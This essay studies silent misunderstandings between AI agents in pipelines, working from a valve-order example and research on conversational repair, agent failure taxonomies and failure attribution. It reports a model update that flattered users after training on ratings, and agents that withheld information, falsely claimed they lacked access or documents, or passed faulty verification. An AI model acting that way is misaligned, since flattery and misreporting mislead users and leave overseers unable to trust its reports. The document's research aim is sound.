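# Detecting silent misunderstanding between AI agents when no human reacts

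## How people catch misunderstandings, and what agent pipelines lack

A silent misunderstanding between AI agents occurs when one agent acts on a meaning that the sender of a message did not intend, the difference affects the result, and nobody involved notices. This matters in practice because companies now chain agents together and let them pass work along with no person reading the messages in between. An agent here is a language model that works towards a task over several steps, using tools and messages. A pipeline is a set of agents in which one agent's output becomes another's input, and a handoff is the point at which one agent passes a task, a result or both to the next. The principal is the person or organisation the pipeline works for. At each step, an agent can use only its context, which is the text available to it when it produces its next output. A trace is the record of a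 run's messages, tool calls and outputs.

Suppose a buyer asks such a pipeline for the cheapest 500 valves with "delivery by Friday". The buyer needs them for a repair job that starts on Saturday, and a late part would cost $5,000. A planner agent passes the request to a search agent, which takes "delivery" to mean the day the goods leave the supplier, but the buyer meant the day they arrive. The search agent finds two suppliers. Supplier A charges $10,100, and its valves would arrive on Thursday. Supplier B charges $9,400 and dispatches on Friday, so its valves would arrive the following Tuesday. The search agent marks both "meets_deadline: true" because both would dispatch by Friday. A comparison agent then ranks them by price, and a purchasing agent orders from B.

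Every format and budget check passes. The buyer has saved $700 on the price but will lose $5,000 on the delay. Each agent after the search step handled its input correctly. A new purchasing clerk might have made the same misreading, but people would have had several chances to catch it before anyone placed the order.

### Grounding and repair

Speakers act as if they know that a listener may not have taken in what they said. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, discuss a recorded exchange in which a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She answers "have a car?", he says "yeah", and only then does she tell him no. He had not succeeded in asking his question until she understood it. Clark and Brennan use the term grounding for the process by which people add what they have just said to their common ground, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that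 they share and know they share. They stop working at this when both believe that the listener has understood the speaker "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes", which need not be perfect understanding. The criterion is stricter for some purposes than for others.

On this account, every contribution to a conversation has two phases. The speaker presents an utterance, and the listener accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. A listener may not notice the utterance, may notice it without hearing it properly, may hear the words correctly without understanding what the speaker meant, or may understand the meaning too. The woman with the car asked her question because she could tell that she hadn't understood what the speaker meant. The search agent is a harder case because it received every word correctly and went ahead as though it had also understood the meaning. A listener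 in that position has no reason to ask a question, so evidence of whether it understood has to come from something else.

A misunderstanding usually shows up in the reply. Clark and Brennan argue that speakers look for positive evidence of understanding rather than assuming they were understood until someone protests. They get it from acknowledgments such as "uh huh", from the listener's continued attention, and above all from a relevant next turn, since an answer normally shows how the listener took the question. In the valve order, the reply "Meets_deadline: true" was relevant to the request but showed almost nothing about what the search agent took the deadline to be. If the reply had been "B ships on Friday", the planner would at least have had a date it could object to.

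People also change how they check understanding when the details matter. In the British calls to directory enquiries that Clark and Brennan cite, customers repeated the number back to the operator more than 70% of the time. To establish which person or object the speaker means, listeners tend to offer a different description and wait for a yes. The two techniques protect against different mistakes. A clerk who repeated "delivery by Friday" word for word would have confirmed the words but kept the misreading, whereas asking "so they leave the warehouse on Friday?" would have exposed it.

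When understanding fails, people turn to what conversation analysts call repair. *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, 1977) distinguishes who starts a repair from who makes it. The speaker of the troublesome words (the trouble source) may start the repair, often within the same sentence. Otherwise the listener starts it, nearly always in the next turn, with "huh?", with a question word such as "who?", by repeating part of what the speaker said, or with "you mean" and a guess. The speaker also gets a later opportunity, after hearing the reply. In one of the paper's transcripts, Annie asks which ones are closed and which are open. Her partner starts pointing out shelters, and Annie explains that she meant the roads. The partner had no doubts and would not have asked. Annie caught the misreading because she was there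 to see the answer, which revealed it.

Listeners start repairs very often. *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) covers 48.5 hours of informal conversation among families and friends in 12 languages, including one sign language, from 8 language families. Listeners signalled trouble 2,053 times, about once every 1.4 minutes. In 95% of cases, the next independent repair began within about four minutes of the last. All 12 languages had the same three basic devices: an open request ("huh?"), a request about one element ("who?"), and an offered interpretation for the speaker to confirm ("she had a boy?"). Listeners tended to use the most specific device they could, which takes them a little more effort but saves the speaker some.

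The figure of 1.4 minutes gives a sense of how much correction ordinary conversation contains, most of it so quick that the participants would hardly remember it. But the figure covers only repairs that listeners started, many of them because of noise or distraction, and doesn't measure how many misunderstandings passed without one. It also comes from relaxed talk among people who know each other, which is very different from a purchase order.

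### Human reactions as an error signal

Chat systems rely partly on the user to catch and repair misunderstandings. In *Performance without understanding*, Pütz and Esposito (2024) told ChatGPT, then running the older model GPT-3.5, that they had dropped a violin on a bottle "and it broke". The chatbot assumed the violin had broken and offered sympathy. When the user objected that the bottle had broken, it apologised for the misunderstanding and changed course. In another version, the user only mentioned pieces of glass, and the chatbot switched to advice about broken glass without acknowledging that its first answer had been wrong. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) similarly write in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* that when an assistant gives a one-shot answer, the human bears most of the burden of repair.

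These efforts also serve as error reports for whoever runs the system. An explicit correction is the most useful, since it shows that something went wrong and often what. A user who rephrases a request has probably not got what they wanted, although they may only be refining it. Abandonment is even weaker evidence, because people also close the window when they are satisfied. Ratings are the easiest to collect and add up. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes trials of new models on a small number of users, in which the company looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers side by side, and patterns of use. It also describes using the thumbs ratings as a reward in training, on the reasoning that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong".

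That reasoning is sound, but a monitor also depends on the converse, that a thumbs-down or some other reaction usually follows when something goes wrong. The evidence for this is much weaker.

### Errors that draw no complaint

Even face to face, people let errors pass. Schegloff and colleagues describe a saleswoman who calls one perfume "the newest fragrances". Her customer says "uh huh" and the sale goes on. Letting a slip pass is usually sensible, because it doesn't matter for what the people are trying to do.

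People let more misunderstandings pass when they talk with machines. In *Co-constructing intersubjectivity with artificial conversational agents*, Corti and Gillespie (2016) had people talk with Cleverbot, an older chatbot that often produced nonsense. Some participants read its replies on a screen, while others sat opposite a person who spoke them aloud. In each group, the experimenters told some participants in advance that a machine generated the words, but not others. An earlier version of the study, in Corti's *Developing the cyranoid method*, gives figures for 108 conversations and 3,612 chatbot turns. The odds that participants responded to a turn by starting a repair were 41% lower when they knew the words came from a machine, and 32% lower when they read the words on a screen instead of hearing a person speak them.

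In one exchange from the transcripts, a person asked Cleverbot for its opinion on a strike on the London Underground, got a sentence about a celestial being and divine intervention, and answered "Fair enough". When people asked for clarification, Cleverbot supplied it only about 22% of the time on average. In every condition, people carried on with whatever it had said in more than half of such cases. Someone checking those logs only for complaints would have missed most of the communication problems.

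It is uncertain how far this carries over to present systems. Asking Cleverbot to explain itself was mostly a waste of effort, and people who know they are talking to a capable model may expect more from asking. Corti also suggests that the reluctance to ask could turn out to be a historical artifact. But users have less reason to look for mistakes when an assistant is fluent and attentive.

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this with 180 people and a current-style assistant. Each participant worked through three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock that had to be installed within a week. One of the three recommendations met every requirement in the brief, and each of the other two broke one. For half of the participants, the assistant first asked two clarifying questions about their preferences, and its recommendation respected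 the answers. These participants felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking, wrote fewer follow-up requests and accepted more recommendations unchanged, including faulty ones. They were more likely to accept a broken requirement when a question had touched on that part of the decision.

So the same behaviour by the assistant raised satisfaction and reduced the number of objections, but left the errors in place. A dashboard built on user reactions would have recorded an improvement. Comparing the recommendation with the brief was enough to find the errors. Yet in a pilot where 21 people each saw one broken requirement and one factual error, six caught the broken requirement and one caught the factual error. The participants were earning only a few pounds and nobody had told them to look for mistakes, so a buyer with $5,000 at risk would presumably read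 more carefully. Even so, 143 of the 180 had said that they always or often compare options and check details themselves when they work with AI.

Ratings have a further weakness when a developer trains on them, because the model learns to produce whatever earns a good rating. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. According to OpenAI, the update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward, which, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal that had held flattery in check. Before release, the company's tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. A few expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the trial users' response.

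OpenAI presents this as an early assessment and does not isolate how much the ratings contributed, so the episode is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. It does show that, in a real product used at scale, approval figures can suggest improvement when quality has declined. Part of the trouble is that people rate an answer when they read it, before they experience the consequences. The buyer of the valves, for example, might well have given the order confirmation a thumbs-up on Wednesday. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

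### What goes missing between agents

Human reactions are an incomplete source of evidence, but inside a pipeline there are none. The buyer speaks to the planner at one end and receives an order at the other. At the handoff where "delivery" changed its meaning, the planner was in Annie's position because it had passed on the request and received the reply. But the reply did not show how the request had been interpreted, and the planner did not check. The comparison agent was in a worse position because it never dealt with the buyer. By the time the buyer reacts, the repair crew may be idle, and the complaint will be about late valves, with nothing to connect it to a handoff several steps earlier.

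Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, gives a similar but graver example. A head of state asks an AI assistant to write to the defence ministry but doesn't say whether the ministry should prepare for an action or carry it out. The assistant chooses the more consequential reading. The ministry's own assistant takes the letter for an order, and the minister reads a summary with no hedging and concludes that the matter is urgent. Each step involves an ordinary slip that people make daily, and no step gives anyone a chance to correct it. Abbaschian concludes that misunderstandings have not become more frequent, but that the rate at which they are caught has changed. The paper is conceptual and the example is invented, so its argument about how such channels work is not backed by counts. It also overstates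 the problem when it describes an agent as unable to notice its own misreading. Language models can ask clarifying questions, as the assistant in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues did, though how often agents ask one another still has to be measured.

Some of the loss comes from the medium. Clark and Brennan list eight properties of a medium that affect grounding, including whether partners can see each other, hear each other, and receive a message as it is produced. Face-to-face talk has six of the eight. Email, the closest of their cases to a message between agents, has only two: the sender can revise a message before sending it, and the receiver can review it afterwards. Poelitz and colleagues note that written exchange may also delay the discovery of errors, particularly when a misunderstanding spreads over several turns.

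Reviewability is still useful, however, because a written message, unlike speech, stays available to both partners and, as Clark and Brennan add, even to a third party. The trace of the valve order preserves the buyer's phrase and the search agent's answer, so a person or a program could compare them before the purchasing agent spends any money. But a search of the trace for signs of trouble would find nothing, because no participant had any doubt to express.

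## What counts as a silent misunderstanding

To find the misread deadline in the valve order, someone would have to compare the meaning the buyer had in mind with the meaning the search agent acted on. Abbaschian builds a formal definition of misunderstanding on this comparison. M stands for the meaning that a speaker wants to communicate. The speaker puts M into words, and the listener works out a meaning from the words that arrive, written M̂ ("M-hat"). A function d gives the distance between the two, either as a difference in meaning or as the loss from acting on the wrong one. A misunderstanding exists when

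d(M, M̂) ≥ τ

The difference becomes material at the threshold τ (tau). Abbaschian counts a difference as material if it would lead the listener to a different action, commitment or conclusion from the one the speaker wanted.

In the valve order, M is "the valves arrive by Friday" and M̂ is "the valves leave the supplier by Friday". Under M, only supplier A qualifies, and the buyer pays $10,100. Under M̂, both suppliers qualify and the pipeline orders from B, which costs the buyer $14,400 including the delay. If d measures money, the distance is $4,300. The misreading is material because it changed the supplier. If the search agent had instead read "by Friday" as "arriving by noon on Friday", the order would still have gone to A, whose valves arrive on Thursday.

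The formula is only as useful as its distance measure d, and Abbaschian doesn't supply one. For a purchase order, d can be the difference in money or days. It is much less clear how to measure the distance between two readings of a research summary, although people can often still say whether the difference would have changed a decision.

Abbaschian reserves "misunderstanding" for differences above the threshold. It is more convenient to call any difference between M and M̂ a misunderstanding, and to call it "material" when it crosses the threshold, because the same misreading can be harmless in one order and expensive in the next. A silent misunderstanding is then a material one that no participant has recognised.

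### Detection and recoverability

The formula doesn't include whether anyone notices the misunderstanding. If a misunderstanding had to go unnoticed to count, the search agent's misreading would stop being one as soon as the planner spotted it, even while the search agent was still filtering by the wrong date. We also couldn't measure what share of misunderstandings a monitor catches, because each one would drop out of the count once caught.

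Abbaschian treats detection as a separate question, with three possible states:

- **Undetected.** No participant recognises the difference, as in the original valve order.
- **Detected but unresolved.** The planner notices that B's valves would arrive on Tuesday and queries it, but the search agent repeats that B meets the deadline and the order goes through.
- **Detected and resolved.** The planner asks whether the date is for dispatch or arrival, and the search agent then rules out B.

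A silent misunderstanding can later be discovered and corrected. When the buyer complains about the missing valves, the agents in the pipeline may come to understand the deadline fully, but the $5,000 is already lost. Repair in this sense restores understanding without undoing the consequences, so a check is most useful before the first irreversible step.

A monitor also has its own threshold, which Abbaschian writes as γ (gamma). It estimates from the record how likely a material misunderstanding is, and raises an alarm when the estimate reaches γ. Lowering γ produces more alarms, some of them false, but doesn't change the number of misunderstandings.

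Recoverability is the chance of bringing the difference back below τ within a given number of further turns, using the best available repair. It depends on whether the exchange produces evidence of the difference, whether a participant can see that evidence, and whether anyone still has an opportunity to ask. A larger difference isn't necessarily harder to recover from. If the search agent had looked for trumpet valves, the comparison agent would have received a list of brass instrument parts and might well have stopped, whereas the misread deadline produced an ordinary quotation from an ordinary supplier. McRoy and Hirst (1995) say in *The Repair of Speech Act Misunderstandings by Abductive Inference* that participants presume they have understood when they detect nothing unusual.

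In fog at Tenerife in 1977, the captain of a departing aircraft radioed that they were now at takeoff, meaning that the aircraft had begun its takeoff roll. The controller thought it was waiting at the takeoff position. Abbaschian, who uses the accident as an example, notes that the conversation continued without settling how the controller had understood the message. The aircraft hit another on the runway, and 583 people died.

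### Other reasons the valves might be late

Ambiguity is a property of the message, and it doesn't always cause a misunderstanding. "Delivery by Friday" has two readings, but the search agent may pick the right one. Disagreement requires correct understanding. If the search agent knew the buyer wanted the valves on site by Friday and recommended B anyway because it was cheaper, it would have rejected the instruction without misreading it.

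A deceived listener typically understands exactly what the speaker wanted it to. For example, a supplier's sales agent might promise arrival on Friday when its records show Tuesday, and the search agent would read the promise correctly. A factual error can produce the same false date without dishonesty, for instance if the search agent relies on an old shipping table. Hirst, McRoy and colleagues (1994), in *Repairing conversational misunderstandings and non-understandings*, use the term misconception for an error in what a participant already believed. An agent that passes on such an error without expressing doubt makes a confident error, which can spread through a pipeline even when every later agent reads it correctly.

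If the planner's request never arrives, there is no silent misunderstanding, because the search agent has no M̂ to compare with anything. A damaged message can cause one if, for example, the system cuts off the line "must be on site for Saturday" and the search agent builds the wrong meaning from what is left.

The categories can also overlap. An agent that wrongly believes the valve trade uses "delivery" to mean dispatch has a misconception, and misunderstands the buyer because of it. In most of these cases the buyer sees the same result, that no valves have arrived on Saturday, so you need the trace to tell the cases apart. The remedies differ, since clearer wording won't correct an outdated shipping table.

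### Hard cases

If B had charged $10,400 and nothing else in the example had changed, the comparison agent would have chosen A as the cheaper supplier, and the valves would have arrived on Thursday. The search agent would still have misread the deadline.

Brian Loar published a similar puzzle in 1976. Smith and Jones have been talking about a man they see on the train every morning. Smith then says "He is a stockbroker" about a man on television, and Jones thinks Smith means the man on the train. Neither realises that the man on television is the man on the train. Jones has picked out the right person but has not understood Smith. Onofri argues in *Loar's Puzzle, Similarity, and Knowledge of Reference* that Jones did not know whom Smith meant, because Jones was right only by luck.

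Many philosophers have instead held that Smith and Jones fail because they think of the man in such different ways. Onofri replies with the example of a hotel guard who sees on a camera that someone is following a guest, and texts the guest "You are in danger". The guest understands the message, even though he had glanced at the same blurred footage and failed to recognise himself. Onofri seems right, and this matters for software because one agent can store a deadline as a sentence and another as a number without any misunderstanding between them.

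Under the consequence test, the misreading in the lucky order made no difference to the purchase, which was the one the buyer wanted. But it could still matter later, because the search agent also wrongly concluded that B met the deadline, and another agent could reuse that conclusion. It makes sense to record the case as a near miss, whereas a test that graded only the final order would count it as a success.

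Agents can also understand each other and both be wrong about what the principal meant. If the planner takes "delivery" to mean dispatch and writes "must ship by Friday", the search agent will read that correctly, and the whole misunderstanding lies between the buyer and the planner. Abbaschian analyses only links between two parties and leaves longer chains for later work. A pipeline needs a second comparison, between what each agent acts on and what the principal meant. These can differ materially even when no single handoff contains a material difference. "By Friday" might become "by the end of the week" and then "by Sunday", with each rewording looking harmless to the agent that receives it. A change in the goal that nobody decided on is called goal drift.

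An instruction may also have no determinate meaning. In Abbaschian's constructed example, a manager gives a colleague until Friday to "look into" a client's account. The colleague delivers a risk analysis. The manager rejects it but can't explain what would have been right, then asks for a phone call to the client instead, and later for a brief summary to use in a meeting. Abbaschian classes this as a misunderstanding caused by the manager's unsettled intention. It seems better to call the instruction unfinished. The manager had no M when making the request, so the formula has nothing to compare the colleague's reading with. The colleague could still have misunderstood the instruction by doing something the manager could not have wanted, such as closing the account. Within the range of what a principal might want, an agent goes wrong when it picks one reading and reports the result as what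 the principal asked for.

Researchers can avoid this problem in tests by starting from a complete instruction. Lee, Sehwag and colleagues (2026) take well-specified agent tasks and remove information, for example about the goal. Researchers can then check the original to see what the shortened instruction meant. In ordinary work, there is often no fuller version to check.

Finally, an agent may notice the ambiguity and say nothing. Hirst and colleagues distinguish misunderstanding from not understanding. A listener who has not understood finds no interpretation, or can't choose between several, and is aware of the problem. A listener who has misunderstood settles on one interpretation and believes it is correct. A search agent that notes in its working that "delivery" could mean two things, and then wrongly chooses dispatch, is between the two because it has identified the ambiguity but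 not its mistake.

Abbaschian points out that uncertainty differs from misunderstanding, since a listener can be unsure and act correctly, or be certain and wrong. So this search agent's mistake is still a silent misunderstanding. It is easier to recover from than the original one, though, because a monitor that can read the agent's working could find the doubt written down.

A misunderstanding is silent when nobody has recognised it, so one that an agent notices but doesn't mention does not count. Hirst and colleagues mention speakers who realise that someone has misunderstood them and do nothing, perhaps to avoid awkwardness. Similarly, a planner that saw the wrong date and did nothing would have detected the problem but left it unresolved.

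### Whose meaning is the standard

Courts have long dealt with parties who read the same words differently. Open Textbooks' *Konic International Corporation v. Spokane Computer Services, Inc* recounts a well-known case in which two parties agreed on a sale of cotton to come from Bombay on a ship called the Peerless. Two ships with very different sailing times had that name, and each party had a different one in mind. The court held that they had no binding contract.

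The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, also covers cases where only one party had reason to know what the other meant. In those cases, the other party's meaning prevails, according to the text in Open Casebook's *Interpretation*. If the buyer's request had mentioned the Saturday repair, the search agent would have had reason to know that arrival mattered. With only the words "delivery by Friday", the answer might depend on what the valve trade usually means by delivery.

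These rules decide what binds two parties with their own interests. Agents in a pipeline work for the principal, so what the principal meant has to be the standard for the final result, even if the principal expressed it badly. Valves that arrive later than the buyer meant are still late, though the buyer may be partly to blame for making a vague request.

Checking a reading against the sender's meaning helps find the handoff where the reading changed, but it can give the opposite result from checking against the principal's meaning. If the buyer wants an item to arrive by Friday, the planner wrongly writes "must ship by Friday", and the search agent happens to take "ship" to mean "arrive", then the search agent has misunderstood the planner but got the buyer's meaning right.

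The definition can work without settling the contested question of whether a language model, such as the planner, intends anything by its messages. Abbaschian asks for observable evidence of M, such as a later correction, a subsequent action or the structure of the task.

Courts also look to outward evidence. In *Embry v. Hargadine* (1907), included in Open Casebook's *Formation*, an employee whose contract had run out told the company's president that he would leave unless he got another year. By the employee's account, the president answered, "Go ahead, you're all right", and told him not to worry. The president denied this, and the company dismissed the employee a few weeks later. The court held that if the employee's account was true, he had a contract whatever the president privately intended, because a reasonable person would have taken those words as agreement and the employee did.

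This kind of outward test suits agents well. If the planner's schedule has the repair starting on Saturday, there is good reason to think it used "delivery" to mean arrival. If the planner only copied the buyer's phrase, the trace may not support either reading, leaving only the buyer's meaning for comparison.

For a human principal, outward signs should count as evidence of M but not replace it. Otherwise, if a reasonable reader could take "delivery" to mean dispatch, the case would not count as a misunderstanding, even though the valves were still on a lorry.

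### A count from human dialogue

Counting silent misunderstandings requires a record of both what the speaker meant and what the listener understood, and most conversations don't provide one. The HCRC MapTask corpus comes close. In each of its 128 recorded dialogues, one person (the giver) describes a route marked on their map to another person (the follower), who has to draw it on a second map. They can't see each other's maps, which differ by design. Some landmarks are on only one map, some have different names, and some appear twice on the giver's map but once on the follower's.

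In *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue*, Li, Gatt and Poesio (2025) used GPT-5 to mark which landmark the speaker meant at each mention and which one the listener understood. The two matched in 72.1% of 13,077 mentions. In 26.0%, the reference was still unresolved, for instance because the speaker was only asking whether the listener's map had such a landmark. In 239 mentions (1.8%), the listener had settled on the wrong landmark.

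That figure already depends on a judgement about what is material. It was 7.07% before Li and colleagues merged ten pairs of names, such as "old mill" and "mill wheel", that stood for the same spot on the two maps. People who used different names for one place usually sorted out the difference quickly.

The risk also varied greatly with how the two maps differed. The rate was 0.2% for landmarks that were identical on both maps and 3.2% for those on only one map. It was 12.0%, or 115 of 956 mentions, for landmarks that appeared twice on the giver's map and once on the follower's. A follower who can't find a landmark can say so, but one who finds a single vast meadow has no reason to ask which meadow the giver means. The search agent would be in the same position if its supplier data had only one date marked "delivery".

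In one of the dialogues, the giver meant the lower of two vast meadows, but the follower's map showed only the upper one. When the follower asked "a vast meadow?", the giver confirmed it, so they agreed on the name while meaning different meadows. The follower then described where the meadow was, and the giver accepted the description, so both were now talking about the upper one. Later the giver mentioned the lower meadow again, and the follower couldn't find it.

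Zhu, Rim and Pustejovsky (2026), in *From Propositional to Perceptual Asymmetry*, found that this kind of relapse was common. When they grouped all mentions of the same landmark within a dialogue, 37.0% of the groups for doubled landmarks contained at least one misunderstanding, compared with 0.9% for identical landmarks. In 38.9%, the participants agreed on the landmark and later lost that agreement. The 239 cases come to nearly two per dialogue. The rate per mention can therefore be low even when the rate per task is high.

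The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain because a language model annotated the mentions. One of the researchers checked 504 mentions by hand and found at least one annotation error in 28 of them (5.6%), about three times the 1.8% rate of misunderstanding. Many of the errors concerned whether the listener had settled on any landmark, so they don't translate directly into wrong counts. Annotation errors are less likely to explain the gap between 0.2% and 12.0%, although they could well cluster around the confusing landmarks.

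GPT-5 also missed what may have been the most serious misunderstanding in the corpus. In one dialogue, the giver mistook the finish for the starting point, and the two participants misunderstood each other for nearly half the conversation. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 overlooked this partly because it could see both maps and treated the contradictions as noise. *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026) has since used the same annotations to test whether vision-language models can detect such mismatches. A monitor that reads every agent's context could make GPT-5's mistake by losing track of what each agent did not know.

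## What studies of failed agent teams can and cannot count

Li and colleagues could count misunderstandings in the map dialogues because they could see both maps. Researchers who study teams of AI agents usually start instead with a run that produced a wrong result and read back through its trace to find out why.

### The MAST taxonomy

The best-known study of this kind produced MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. Mert Cemri, Melissa Pan and colleagues published the study in 2025 and have since revised it, changing the sample and the results. The figures below come from the latest version, released in late 2025.

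The researchers ran seven multi-agent frameworks on tasks such as programming and mathematics. Experts read 150 of the traces closely and developed categories from the failures they found. Three annotators then tested the categories in rounds of about five traces each, roughly 15 in all. In each round they labelled the same traces separately, discussed their disagreements and refined the definitions. On these few traces they reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model then applied the finished definitions to more than 1,600 traces. Its kappa with the human annotators was 0.77.

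MAST sorts 14 failure modes into three categories. System design issues, such as repeating steps or not knowing when to stop, make up 44.2% of the failures. Misalignment between agents makes up 32.3%, and weak verification 23.5%. Six of the modes come close to silent misunderstanding:

| Failure mode | What the agent does | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to ask for clarification | Goes ahead on unclear or incomplete information | 6.8% |
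| Task derailment | Drifts away from the task | 7.4% |
| Information withholding | Keeps back something another agent needs | 0.85% |
| Ignored input | Disregards what another agent told it | 1.9% |
| No or incomplete verification | Skips or skimps on checking the result | 8.2% |
| Incorrect verification | Checks the result but passes a faulty one | 9.1% |

These are shares of all the failures found, so they add up to 100% across the 14 modes. The 6.8% doesn't measure how often an agent with an unclear request fails to ask about it. The shares also depend on which systems and tasks were sampled. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still quotes an earlier version, based on just over 200 traces, in which the three categories made up 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30% of failures.

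In one MAST trace, a supervisor agent gave a phone agent an email address to log in with. The phone agent had seen that the login required a phone number but didn't mention it, and the supervisor didn't ask. This is both information withholding and a failure to ask for clarification. The failure was fairly noticeable, though, because the app kept refusing the login.

The valve order would be harder to classify. An annotator could reasonably blame the search agent for not asking what "delivery" meant, the planner for accepting an uninformative answer, or the whole run for disobeying the buyer's instruction. None of these labels would show that two parties read one word differently. Adding up the six modes in the table therefore wouldn't give the share of silent misunderstandings, because the modes include other failures and leave out some misreadings.

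### Studies with newer models

The systems behind MAST ran on models such as GPT-4o, which are now well behind the best. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram et al., 2026) used models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Its agents acted for different people or organisations, and each had documents, tools and permissions that the others couldn't see. Its taxonomy of 20 failure modes comes from more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios.

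The failure mode closest to the valve order is "scope distortion", in which a delegated task drops, narrows or broadens a constraint such as a price ceiling. Other failures began before any agent had sent a message that could be misread. In one scenario, a lead agent had to report on whether a property complied with zoning rules, and the only other agent had the text of those rules. The lead never contacted it, wrote that the excerpts "were not furnished", and relied on another document's account of the rules. The report still scored 0.91 out of 1.

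Agents contacted one another mostly when the task named what the other agent held. Shekkizhar and colleagues also found no run in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim, although agents sometimes repeated a calculation. In a web-search scenario, the only agent with web access tried one tool, was refused, and told its colleague that it had no access. It could have used another tool but didn't, and the team scored zero.

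These runs show that current models still have such failures, but not how often they occur. The researchers used automated tagging, with people checking the tags that mattered most, and they claim only to show which failures occur.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), an Anthropic Fellows Program project, measured how much worse teams of agents did than a single coordinator. In its 77 scenarios, several users had competing requests for a shared resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. Either one coordinator served everyone, or each user had a separate agent that could message the others. The teams did worse in all four environments. With Claude Opus 5, teams sharing a computing budget reached 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% for the coordinator. At the clinic, the success rates were 70.5% for the teams and 84.3% for the coordinator.

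In a third environment, personal assistants placed a group order or booked a trip, and one user had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. Depending on the model, the agent that committed the group to an order or booking had been sent the request in 94–99% of cases, but had it in context when committing in only 47–67%. The outcome met the request in 56–68% of cases when it was in that agent's context and 19–36% when it wasn't.

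An agent that hasn't seen a request can't have misunderstood it, but the two failures look much the same in the log, which shows a sent message and a completed order. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 cases and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73.1% came out right, compared with 45.5% when they reran them unchanged.

A different problem in the clinic scenarios was that agents often failed to act on information they already had. In some scenarios, the facts that made a patient urgent arrived over several calls. For 57% of the patients whom Opus 5's teams failed to book in time, the agent handling the case had all the facts. The team's success rate across all the clinic scenarios rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's, when agents were told to insist on a same-day visit, act on what other callers said and book before ending the call. Much of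 the gap between the team and the coordinator therefore came from this failure to act, so the gap is not a measure of misunderstanding.

Paliskara and colleagues are releasing 74 of the scenarios as a benchmark called MAMUBench. Running each one once with an Opus 5 team uses about 3.4 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process), so most researchers will be unable to do repeated runs.

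Their result also depends on the agents having different users. In Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), teams of GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5 agents worked on one programming task at a time. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as a single agent, but their scores differed significantly from the single agent's in only one of the four settings.

### Finding the agent and the step

When a run has failed, its developers want to know what to fix. Failure attribution is the task of finding the responsible agent and step afterwards. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the responsible step by asking what would have happened without the mistake. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a mistake that agent i made at step t, replace it with a correct action, and let the later steps follow correctly from there. This gives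 a new run, τ′. The mistake was decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

If a run contains several decisive mistakes, the earliest counts as the cause.

In the valve order, a correct answer from the search agent would have led the pipeline to buy from supplier A, so the misreading was decisive. But the planner could have prevented the misreading one step earlier by writing "must arrive by Friday". Whether the planner is to blame depends on whether an annotator thinks copying the buyer's phrase was a mistake. The definition requires assigning the failure to one agent, which is awkward when the failure is a misunderstanding between two.

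Zhang and colleagues built a dataset called Who&When from 184 failures in 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling which agent and which step caused each failure, and were initially unsure about 15–30% of their labels. At best, language models identified the correct agent in 53.5% of cases and the correct step in 14.2%.

Later methods do better. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports higher step accuracy than the earlier methods it compares on both parts of Who&When, though every method is still much better at finding the agent than the step. *VERSE* (2026) describes a system that found the exact step in 36.9% of 1,354 runs with a planted fault, and came within one step in 57.3%. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) reports 54.5% step accuracy for both GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 55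 failures that arose without a planted fault. These figures come from different tasks, so they don't form a single trend, but even the best result misses the step in nearly half the cases.

Some scores are much higher, but Xu and Gao explain why they are misleading. Labelling real failures by hand is slow, so researchers often plant errors instead. *ReCast* (2026) describes the largest such collection, Who&When Pro, which has 12,326 failures. Its creators injected an error into a successful run and kept the result if the run then failed. This makes the responsible step certain, but the planted error may not look like a natural one.

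Xu and Gao trained a simple classifier that looks at the words of one step at a time and can't compare steps. Given only the agent's reasoning, it found the planted error in all 311 runs from one agent system and in 95.2% of 3,276 runs from another. In the first system, planting the error also left every later step without any reasoning. Language models trained on those runs learned to find the error by where the reasoning stopped. They scored at least 99.7%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning after the error.

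On a benchmark that mixes both kinds of failure, a similar classifier found 65.7% of the planted errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones. The natural failures came largely from different kinds of task, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a method that relies on odd wording is particularly unsuited to detecting silent misunderstandings. The search agent would have written "meets_deadline: true" about supplier A whether or not it had understood the deadline.

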